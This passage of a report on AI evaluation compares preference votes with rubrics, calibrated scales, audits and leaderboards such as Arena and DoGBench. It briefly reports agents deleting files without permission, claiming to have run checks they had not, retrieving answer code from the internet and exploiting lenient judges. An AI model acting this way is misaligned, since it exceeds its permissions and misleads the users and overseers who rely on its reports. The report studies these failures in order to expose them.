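Hou and colleagues point out that people who collect votes often leave the standard of judgment unstated and expect a model to learn it from the choices. But voters may not have a consistent standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that when answers have mixed strengths, people judge by whichever quality stands out. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, lists other influences on votes, including formatting, response speed, and users not reading both answers carefully.

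Suppose voters prefer answers with tables because tables look organised. The extracting model will then list tables as a difference between the answers, and the selection step will keep that criterion because it matches the votes. The bias is now a written standard, which judges will apply consistently.

Some of PReMISE's criteria may have arisen this way. The list it derived from Arena's expert prompts calls for comparisons in tables and labelled section headers. The list from HelpSteer3, another set of votes, discourages bullet points unless the user asks for them. The list from a third set has one criterion for answering on the user's premise "without challenging it" and another for using the first sentence to correct false claims, so an answer to a question with a false premise can't meet both.

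These lists are useful evidence of what each group of voters rewarded. An evaluator who uses one as a standard of quality needs a reason for each criterion beyond the votes. Roy and colleagues exclude rubrics for goals that should override preferences, such as safety limits.

Pairs of answers can also reveal missing criteria when nobody has voted on them. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria while a model is in training. At each step, a second language model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. This second model writes criteria for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, then removes duplicates. Eight comparisons per prompt yield about eight new criteria.

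In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for stating that limewater turns milky. Two answers state this and get full marks. One also usefully explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. This difference doesn't affect the rubric scores and shows up only when the answers are compared.

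Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Finding an important omission therefore matters more than finding several trivial ones. Their method improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric, including on test rubrics that contained none of the added criteria. It doesn't reflect voters' tastes, but it depends on which criteria the comparing model identifies and how it weights them.

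### Learning how people combine criteria

When people have given both criterion scores and an overall rating, an analyst can estimate how they combine the scores into the rating. Analysts usually fit a linear formula, which gives each criterion one weight. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assume only that raising one criterion's score never lowers the overall rating if the other scores stay the same. Their algorithm can therefore find thresholds and interactions. It also penalises departures from a linear formula, setting the size of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data. The result stays close to linear when there is little data or when people do add up weighted scores.

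A linear fit can mislead, as this invented example shows. Readers score answers from 1 to 3 on accuracy and clarity. Raising accuracy from 1 (dangerously wrong) to 2 (acceptable) adds 6 points to the overall rating, but raising it from 2 to 3 adds nothing. Each step in clarity adds 1 point. Of 100 answers, 2 have an accuracy score of 1, 49 have a 2 and 49 have a 3, and clarity is unrelated to accuracy.

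The linear fit gives accuracy a weight of about 0.6 per step and clarity a weight of 1. An analyst would conclude that readers care more about clarity, and would expect a dangerously wrong answer to lose 0.6 points instead of 6. The 98 acceptable answers dominate the fit, and accuracy makes no difference among them. Kitch and Shah prove that an unbalanced sample can reverse the apparent importance of two criteria in this way. Such preferences aren't unusual. In a kidney allocation study they cite, 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

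Their algorithm reduced the estimated avoidable error on Tripadvisor hotel ratings by as much as 69% compared with a linear fit. Its predictions of individual ratings improved only modestly, because guests who gave the same criterion scores still gave very different overall ratings. The method is more useful for understanding a group's priorities than for predicting one person's rating.

Kitch and Shah also applied it to reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, where reviewers score each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the overall rating. Kitch and Shah then compared each reviewer's overall rating with the one the community would typically give for the same criterion scores. In a simplified model of the conference, removing these differences would change nearly 16% of decisions on papers.

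A large difference is a good reason to reread a review, but it doesn't show that the reviewer was wrong. The reviewer may have found a serious problem that none of the three criteria covers. The learned pattern also depends on criterion scores that the halo effect may have distorted. The basic assumption fails for a criterion such as word count, where more is better only up to a point.

The method needs many complete evaluations. Pan and colleagues tested an alternative that needs less data, using up to four earlier choices from each of 80 raters to narrow the range of weights that rater might give the criteria. This settled 110 more comparisons than the strict rule, under which a winner can't be worse on any criterion. But the added decisions were wrong in 16 of the 106 cases where the rater had named an overall winner. For two raters, no set of weights fitted even these few choices.

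### Putting verdicts on a common scale

Bradley–Terry scores have meaning only within the set of items that judges compared. The best of ten poor answers to one question can get the same score as the best of ten excellent answers to another. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared rubric to solve this problem for search results.

A language model first compares the documents found for one query, in groups of ten, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts them in order. The model then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document. The final step relies on item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams with some questions in common. Here the documents are the students and the criteria are the questions. If *q* is a document's quality, then:

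P(document meets the criterion) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*(*q* − *b*)))

The criterion's difficulty, *b*, is the quality at which a document has a 50% chance of meeting it. Its discrimination, *d*, is how sharply that chance rises with quality. For each query, the fit shifts and stretches the Bradley–Terry scores until they match the pattern of yes-or-no verdicts, so that one unit of quality means the same for every query.

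| Criterion | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance of "yes" one unit below and one unit above the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the right topic | −2.57 | 1.17 | 24% and 76% |
| Contains useful information | −2.00 | 1.05 | 26% and 74% |
| Discusses the specific thing asked about | −0.25 | 0.94 | 28% and 72% |
| Answers the question directly | 0.71 | 1.16 | 24% and 76% |
| Treats the topic in depth | 4.12 | 0.69 | 33% and 67% |

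A document with a 50% chance of answering the question directly has only a 9% chance of meeting the last criterion, depth. The depth criterion therefore does little to separate most documents, and it separates even the best ones less sharply than the other criteria separate documents at their own level of difficulty. Its wording may be vague, or depth may be a different quality from relevance, since a short document can answer a question perfectly.

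The fitted values can't show which explanation is right, so a low discrimination is a reason to reread a criterion rather than delete it. In a rubric mostly about style, a safety criterion could have low discrimination because safe answers aren't always stylish. Dropping it would make the evaluation worse, even though the scale would be neater. The fit can also reveal duplicates, since two criteria probably overlap if their verdicts remain closely correlated after the model accounts for overall quality. In this rubric, accounting for overall quality reduced the average correlation between criteria from 0.60 to 0.12.

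To check the scale, Schmidt and colleagues collected 7,080 grades from 46 people who saw neither the scores nor the existing labels. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795 after calibration.

The order of documents within a query comes entirely from the comparisons, so calibration never changes it. If the judge favours long documents, it will still rank them higher whatever the rubric contains. The rubric can also distort the common scale. Of 15 alternative rubrics tested, the only ones that reversed clear differences between search systems had criteria that ignored the query, were all very easy, or were all very hard. The study did not test chatbot answers, whose quality is harder to reduce to one dimension.

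### A worked audit of 100 comparisons

An auditor can also keep votes and criterion verdicts separate and study where they disagree. Suppose chatbots A and B answer 100 food-safety questions. Five people vote on each pair of answers, and the majority picks the better one. Other judges, who don't see the votes, apply a general version of the adviser's rubric: 4 points for correct advice, 2 for a correct reason, 3 for putting the advice in the first sentence, and 1 for using fewer than 100 words.

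| | A scored higher on the rubric | Equal scores | B scored higher on the rubric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters chose A | 44 | 5 | 19 | 68 |
| Voters chose B | 5 | 5 | 22 | 32 |

A wins the vote easily but is only slightly ahead on the rubric. On 24 of the 90 questions with a rubric winner, the vote went the other way. Some disagreement is normal, so the auditor asks a second panel to vote. It disagrees with the first panel on 9 of the 90 questions, so voting noise could explain part of the 24, but probably not all. The vote favored A in 19 of the 24. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

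The auditor reads the 24 pairs and sorts them by their most likely cause.

| Possible cause | What the auditor notices | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty verdict | The rubric winner got points for correct advice that it doesn't contain | 4 |
| Missing criterion | The vote winner lists symptoms to watch for if someone has already eaten the food | 7 |
| Wrong weight | The vote winner explains the reason, while the other answer opens with the advice | 5 |
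| Surface bias in the vote | The vote winner is longer and friendlier, with no better content | 8 |

These are only guesses made with hindsight, so each needs its own test.

The auditor first checks for faulty verdicts, since the other explanations assume that the verdicts are right. Without knowing the votes, two food-safety experts recheck all 24 disagreements and an equal number of agreements. If they rechecked only disagreements, any correction that changed the rubric winner would bring it closer to the vote, and agreement would rise even if the judge made just as many mistakes elsewhere.

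To test the suspected missing criterion, the auditor replaces the list of symptoms in the winning answer with neutral text of the same length, so that the edit doesn't also shorten the answer. New voters then choose between the two answers. In a second version, the auditor adds the symptoms to the losing answer and matches the lengths again.

Even if failing a rubric's criteria lowers an answer's score under another rubric, passing them isn't guaranteed to raise it. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had a model edit answers to 105 HealthBench questions so that they passed or failed every criterion in a rubric written by a language model. They then rescored the answers using physicians' criteria. Edits that made answers fail the model's rubric also substantially lowered their scores on the physicians' criteria. Edits that made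 answers pass barely raised those scores, and had no effect for one of the three models that wrote rubrics.

If the list of symptoms changes votes in both directions, the voters value it. An expert still has to confirm that it belongs in the rubric. The auditor should also test the new criterion on fresh questions, because a criterion written to explain seven cases will fit those seven even if it doesn't apply to others.

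To test the weights, the auditor writes pairs of answers that differ in only two ways: one gives the correct reason, and the other puts the advice first. The current rubric scores the second higher, by 3 points to 2. If most new voters choose the first, their priorities differ from the adviser's. She may still keep her weights because a hurried reader might stop after one sentence. If so, she should state that reason next to her trade-off rule.

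To test for surface bias, an editor gives both answers the same length and tone, and the experts confirm that the content hasn't changed. If the preference disappears, presentation was responsible, but if it survives, the voters saw something in the content that the auditor overlooked. The test is always imperfect because a longer answer may really be better, a problem Yang and colleagues also faced in JudgmentBench. New voters should also have an "unsure" option, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends, because a forced choice between equal answers looks the same in the data as a preference.

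The 66 agreements need checking as well, because voters and rubric judges may both have rewarded confident answers that give dangerous advice. Cross-tabulating their verdicts would not reveal such answers, but the experts' recheck of 24 agreements can. If the auditor chose those 24 at random and the experts find 3 such answers, the total among all 66 could plausibly be from 3 to about 18 (5% to 27%), so the auditor would have the experts check the rest.

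## What users, deployers and affected people can check

The auditor of the food-safety chatbots could read every answer, have experts recheck the verdicts and recruit new voters. People outside an evaluation have only what the evaluator publishes, and how much they need depends on the decision they face. A ranking and a price may be enough for someone choosing between two chatbots, but someone harmed by a chatbot's advice needs to know whether anybody tested for that harm.

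### How Arena moved beyond votes

LMArena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, now calls itself Arena. Constantin reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that its visitors have submitted more than 10 million comparisons. In 2026, the company added several measures of things an overall vote leaves out.

In June, Arena began to rank agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools such as a web browser or a command line. It assigns a model to each session at random, so that differences in the results come from the models and not from the kind of people who choose them. The original ranking averaged five signals, and Arena doesn't ask users to compare two agents.

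| Signal | What Arena counted |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for the task |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after causing a command-line error |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist |

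People can misunderstand these signals if they read only the labels. "Hallucination" usually means a false statement, but an agent that invents a court ruling would still get a perfect score on tool hallucination if it called only real tools. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the method page of the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, also lists a hallucination rate, measured with 3,000 open-answer questions. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Confirmed success depends on what the user noticed, so someone who can't read code may approve a program with a security hole.

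The definitions also change. By November, Arena had cut the signals to four and dropped tool hallucination. It had renamed confirmed success "task completion" and replaced bash recovery with bash reliability, which counts the command-line calls that fail through the agent's own fault. If a model's rank rose between June and November, readers need dated definitions to tell whether the model improved or the change in signals favoured it.

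In October, Arena (2026) introduced an Alignment Index, which compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. It measures unauthorized action (going beyond the user's request or permissions), false attribution, and deceptive completion. Arena found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. User approval is a poor way to detect such failures, because an agent that falsely reports running the tests may get the same approval as one that ran them.

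### Adding fact-checks to the votes

Chat votes have a similar weakness, since few voters look up the claims in an answer. In July, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking:

1. Arena takes a random sample of comparisons and extracts the claims in each answer that a web search could confirm or refute.
2. Search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true.
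3. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.
4. A Bradley–Terry fit combines these results with the votes, giving factuality 25% of the weight by default.

Suppose model A wins 60% of the votes against model B but averages 40% on factuality. In this two-model case, giving factuality a 25% weight lowers A's win rate in the fit to 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40, or 55%, and shrinks its lead from 70 points to 35. At a weight of 50% the models would be level, and above that B would lead. The 25% weight is therefore a value choice, but readers can see it and dispute it.

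Arena checked more than two million claims and found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality scores. As the weight on factuality increased, GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level.

This kind of average ignores how much each error matters. Imagine an answer about the rice with ten claims, all true except that reheating makes it safe. If the checker gives every true claim 1 and every false claim 0, the answer scores 0.90. Another answer makes four claims and correctly warns against reheating, but names the wrong bacterium, so it scores 0.75. The dangerous error lowers the score less because the first answer contains more true claims. The food-safety adviser's rubric avoids this by giving 4 points to the claim about reheating. Arena publishes a sample of the extracted claims, so readers can judge whether the checker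 picks out the important ones.

### Choosing a system

A ranking can show a buyer which system tends to do best on the tasks tested. The buyer also needs to know what "best" includes and whether the tasks resemble their own. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), with figures from 22 November, shows why the breakdown matters.

| Model and setting | Index | Task completion | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
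| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |

Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points but is 8 points behind Sonnet 5.5 on task completion, so its lead must come from the other three signals. The 8-point difference may be noise. Even so, a company that mainly wants users to confirm that the work is done has little reason, based on these figures, to pay four times as much for Fable. A company whose staff often correct the agent midway would look at steerability instead.

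A composite score can also put the wrong system first for a particular buyer. Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DOGBENCH*, tested whether agents can keep user documentation for software up to date. The agent sees a code change or a reported gap, and must either edit the documentation or leave it alone. If *D* is the average quality of the edits that were needed and *N* is the percentage of unnecessary edits that the agent correctly avoided, the composite is their harmonic mean:

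*C* = 2*DN* / (*D* + *N*)

| | Quality of needed edits (*D*) | Unnecessary edits avoided (*N*) | Needed edits delivered without a critical defect | Composite (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 34.1 | 77.1% | 26.8% | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1 | 48.6% | 39.0% | 46.2 |

Qwen ranks first because it more often leaves the documentation alone when it should, although GPT-5.6 Sol writes better edits. Because Liu and colleagues publish the two scores, *D* and *N*, separately, a team could replace their harmonic mean with an ordinary average, weighted by how often its own code changes need new documentation. GPT-5.6 Sol would then lead if more than about 74% of the team's changes needed new documentation.

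Buyers have to look at the test items to find out whether the tested tasks resemble their own. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for this. The user describes a task, and a language model writes three sample test questions for it. The tool then finds the most similar items in a collection of about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and a model removes any that are clearly off topic. A search takes about five seconds.

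When Diddee and colleagues changed a query from programming in Python to programming in Go, the number of available items dropped sharply. A high score for "programming" may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model handles Go. They also found that some of the best models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked close to last when they had to complete a passage on the same subject.

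The tool is less useful for the specific tasks buyers tend to have. A model judge rated 89% of the top 20 results as at least partly relevant for academic topics, but only 56% for practical uses such as winter gardening tips. The lower figure may be because benchmarks contain few items about such uses. If so, a buyer who finds nothing relevant has a good reason to run a small test in-house.

### Answering for the output

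A lawyer who signs a memo drafted by an AI system is responsible for that memo, however well the system performs on average. A ranking can help her choose a drafting tool, but to review the draft she needs per-criterion verdicts and examples that show which errors the tool tends to make.

The breakdown of failures in DoGBench is the kind of record that would help. Liu and colleagues audited 1,267 edits:

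- 45.5% left out something that readers needed to complete their task.
- 36.6% misdescribed how the software behaves.
- 6.1% contained invented content, such as a command that doesn't exist.

Missing steps are about seven times as common as invented commands, but an editor who has heard that AI "hallucinates" might spend most of her time looking for invented commands. In one example, an agent wrote that version 4 of Helm, a software tool, uses a certain method by default when people install or upgrade releases. That is true of new installations, but releases created with version 3 keep the old method after an upgrade. Readers can learn from this example to check whether a general statement holds in every case it covers, which they couldn't learn from a score of 47.3.

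Artificial Analysis uses two tests of office work that give a professional very different information.

| | AA-Briefcase | GDP.pdf |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 91, in 4 scenarios | 100, in 10 fields |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 5 |
| Scoring | An Elo rating from pairwise comparisons, covering rubric-graded task success, analysis and presentation | A language model applies a rubric, and an answer must pass every criterion |
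| Weight in the company's main index | 15% | 5% |
| Private | Yes | No |

The Elo rating doesn't show how many of the 91 AA-Briefcase tasks a system completed acceptably. The GDP.pdf score shows how often an answer met every criterion, but it treats an answer that fails one criterion the same as one that fails them all. If a system meets each of ten criteria 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will pass only about 60% of tasks (0.95¹⁰). A lawyer who reviews every draft could easily fix most of those failures, so she would want the verdict on each criterion. The 60% pass rate matters more to a firm that sends work out unreviewed.

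### Setting a minimum and checking the evaluator

A regulator has to decide whether even the top-ranked system is good enough, which takes a minimum standard and the reasons for it.

Some evaluators limit the score of work that fails a critical requirement. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a task on its workflow test, AutomationBench-AA, if the agent violates a guardrail, and none on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 if a code change fails any "blocking" check. In DoGBench, an edit with a critical defect can score at most 60 out of 100, however many other criteria it meets. Liu and colleagues say they set this ceiling as a policy and didn't derive it from the decisions of the documentation's maintainers, so a regulator can't assume that 60 separates acceptable from unacceptable work. The share of needed edits that an agent delivered without a critical defect is more informative. For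 the best agent, it was only 39%.

The regulator also has to examine the evaluator. Arena sells detailed performance analytics to AI developers and other companies, so some of its customers may be companies whose models it ranks. Constantin reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026. In October, Arena described a training method that used five million of its votes together with rubric scores. A model trained this way ranked second on Arena's own image-generation leaderboard. Both facts are reasons to ask how Arena keeps its roles apart, though neither shows that the rankings are biased.

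Arena has published some of what an outsider needs to check its rankings. Its ranking software is open source, and it has released the history of its leaderboards. It also has a written policy on how often each model appears. Under that policy, the best models appear more often, which Arena says is meant to improve the user experience. An outsider could recompute a ranking with the software and the underlying votes, but not with the leaderboard history alone.

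A regulator should also ask whether a score comes from people. Since July, Arena (2026) has published "AutoEval" scores for models that don't yet have enough human votes. Arena's research found that language-model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do, so automatic scores should be clearly labeled and later compared with the human votes.

### People who never chose the system

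A tenant whose landlord uses an AI agent to answer repair requests might report a leak near an electrical socket and receive a polite reply that doesn't treat it as urgent. She didn't choose the agent, vote on it or write any of the criteria. The most she can learn from a ranking is that the landlord picked a well-regarded product. To challenge the landlord's decision to use the agent, she needs to know whether the evaluation included urgent repairs, what the evaluator counted as a correct reply, how much weight that criterion had, and how often the agent met it.

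Whether such a criterion exists depends partly on who wrote the list. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared criteria from experts in a field, lay users and language models. Lay users emphasised usability and presentation, while the models' criteria were mostly low-level checks tied to the immediate task. After reading outputs, experts added criteria in response to errors and lay users in response to gaps, but the models did neither. The paper recommends involving each group at the stage where it contributes most. For the repair agent, an electrician might write the criterion about leaks near sockets in advance, while tenants might notice only after reading a few replies that none gives a date for the repair.

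People who have never written a rubric may need help. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks a user's draft against a rubric for rubrics, explains its scores and suggests changes. In an experiment with 36 people, the tool improved the rubrics more than simpler feedback did, and participants felt it matched their own judgment better. A language model scored the results, though Bai and colleagues found that its scores agreed well with those of two human experts. Participants wrote their own rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether tenants and a landlord could agree on one.

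When language models write the criteria, an evaluator can compare them with criteria that people wrote independently. Liu and colleagues did this for 21 DoGBench tasks, using criteria from people who maintain the software projects. The generated rubrics covered 89.2% of the maintainers' criteria, weighted by priority.

That figure accounts only for what the generated rubrics left out, not for what they added. If a maintainer's criteria are worth 10 priority points and a rubric covers criteria worth 9 of those points, it scores 0.9 whether it contains 10 criteria or 100. The generated rubrics tended to be longer than the maintainers' rubrics, and maintainers considered many of the additions less important. Maintainers are also not the people who depend on the documentation, so a rubric could match their list and still omit what a beginner needs.

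The maintainers also disagreed about everything except critical defects. Some wanted comprehensive documentation, while others preferred a simple path for the reader. Liu and colleagues concluded that no single set of weights would suit every maintainer. They weighted the criteria equally and released the priority labels and scoring code so that others can apply different weights. If the landlord published the verdicts on the repair agent, a tenants' association could likewise give urgent repairs more weight and publish its own total without judging the replies again.

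### What evaluators can keep private

Evaluators have a good reason not to publish everything, because a system that can find the answers may copy them instead of solving the task. In an audit of an earlier version of DoGBench, 31% of runs had retrieved the original code change from the internet, even though the researchers had disguised the projects' names. The researchers now block internet access. They publish 175 tasks with their rubrics and keep the rubrics and individual scores for the other 117 private.

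This arrangement lets outsiders study the standard without seeing the whole test. They have to trust that the private rubrics resemble the public ones. The random division of tasks makes that plausible, and an inspector could check it confidentially. Artificial Analysis marks five of the nine tests in its main index as private, and those five carry 60% of the weight. Readers can see how much each test counts and how the company scores it, but they can't check whether a particular private task was fair.

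Publishing criteria also creates a risk that developers will train their models to satisfy them, and models can learn to exploit a lenient judge. Secrecy is only a partial defence, since Meta tuned a model for Arena votes, which follow no written criteria. Tenants benefit if a developer trains the repair agent to recognise dangerous leaks, but not if the developer trains it to write "I understand how urgent this is". A criterion that rewards that phrase is a bad one whether or not it is published. An evaluator can publish the criterion about dangerous leaks and keep the test messages private.

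Publishing a long rubric can also make an evaluation look more rigorous than it is. DoGBench has 3,273 criteria, about 16 for each task that needs an edit, and few readers will go through them. Readers can use the priority labels to start with the 798 critical criteria, but that is still a long list. The tenant would learn more from ten failed replies about urgent repairs, each with the criterion it failed and the judge's reason, than from the full list.

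A more fundamental objection is that whoever controls the rubric can leave people out. If the landlord writes it, it may reward short replies and few call-outs, whereas a vote would count every participating tenant equally. That is an advantage of voting, but the majority can still outvote a minority with more at stake, such as the few tenants who have had a dangerous leak.

The landlord could let tenants vote on pairs of replies and propose criteria for the rubric, then publish the votes next to the rubric scores, with separate results for urgent repairs. If tenants kept choosing replies that scored poorly on the rubric, they could ask the landlord to justify or change the criteria. Publishing the results wouldn't oblige the landlord to answer, so tenants would also need someone with the authority to require a response, such as a housing regulator.
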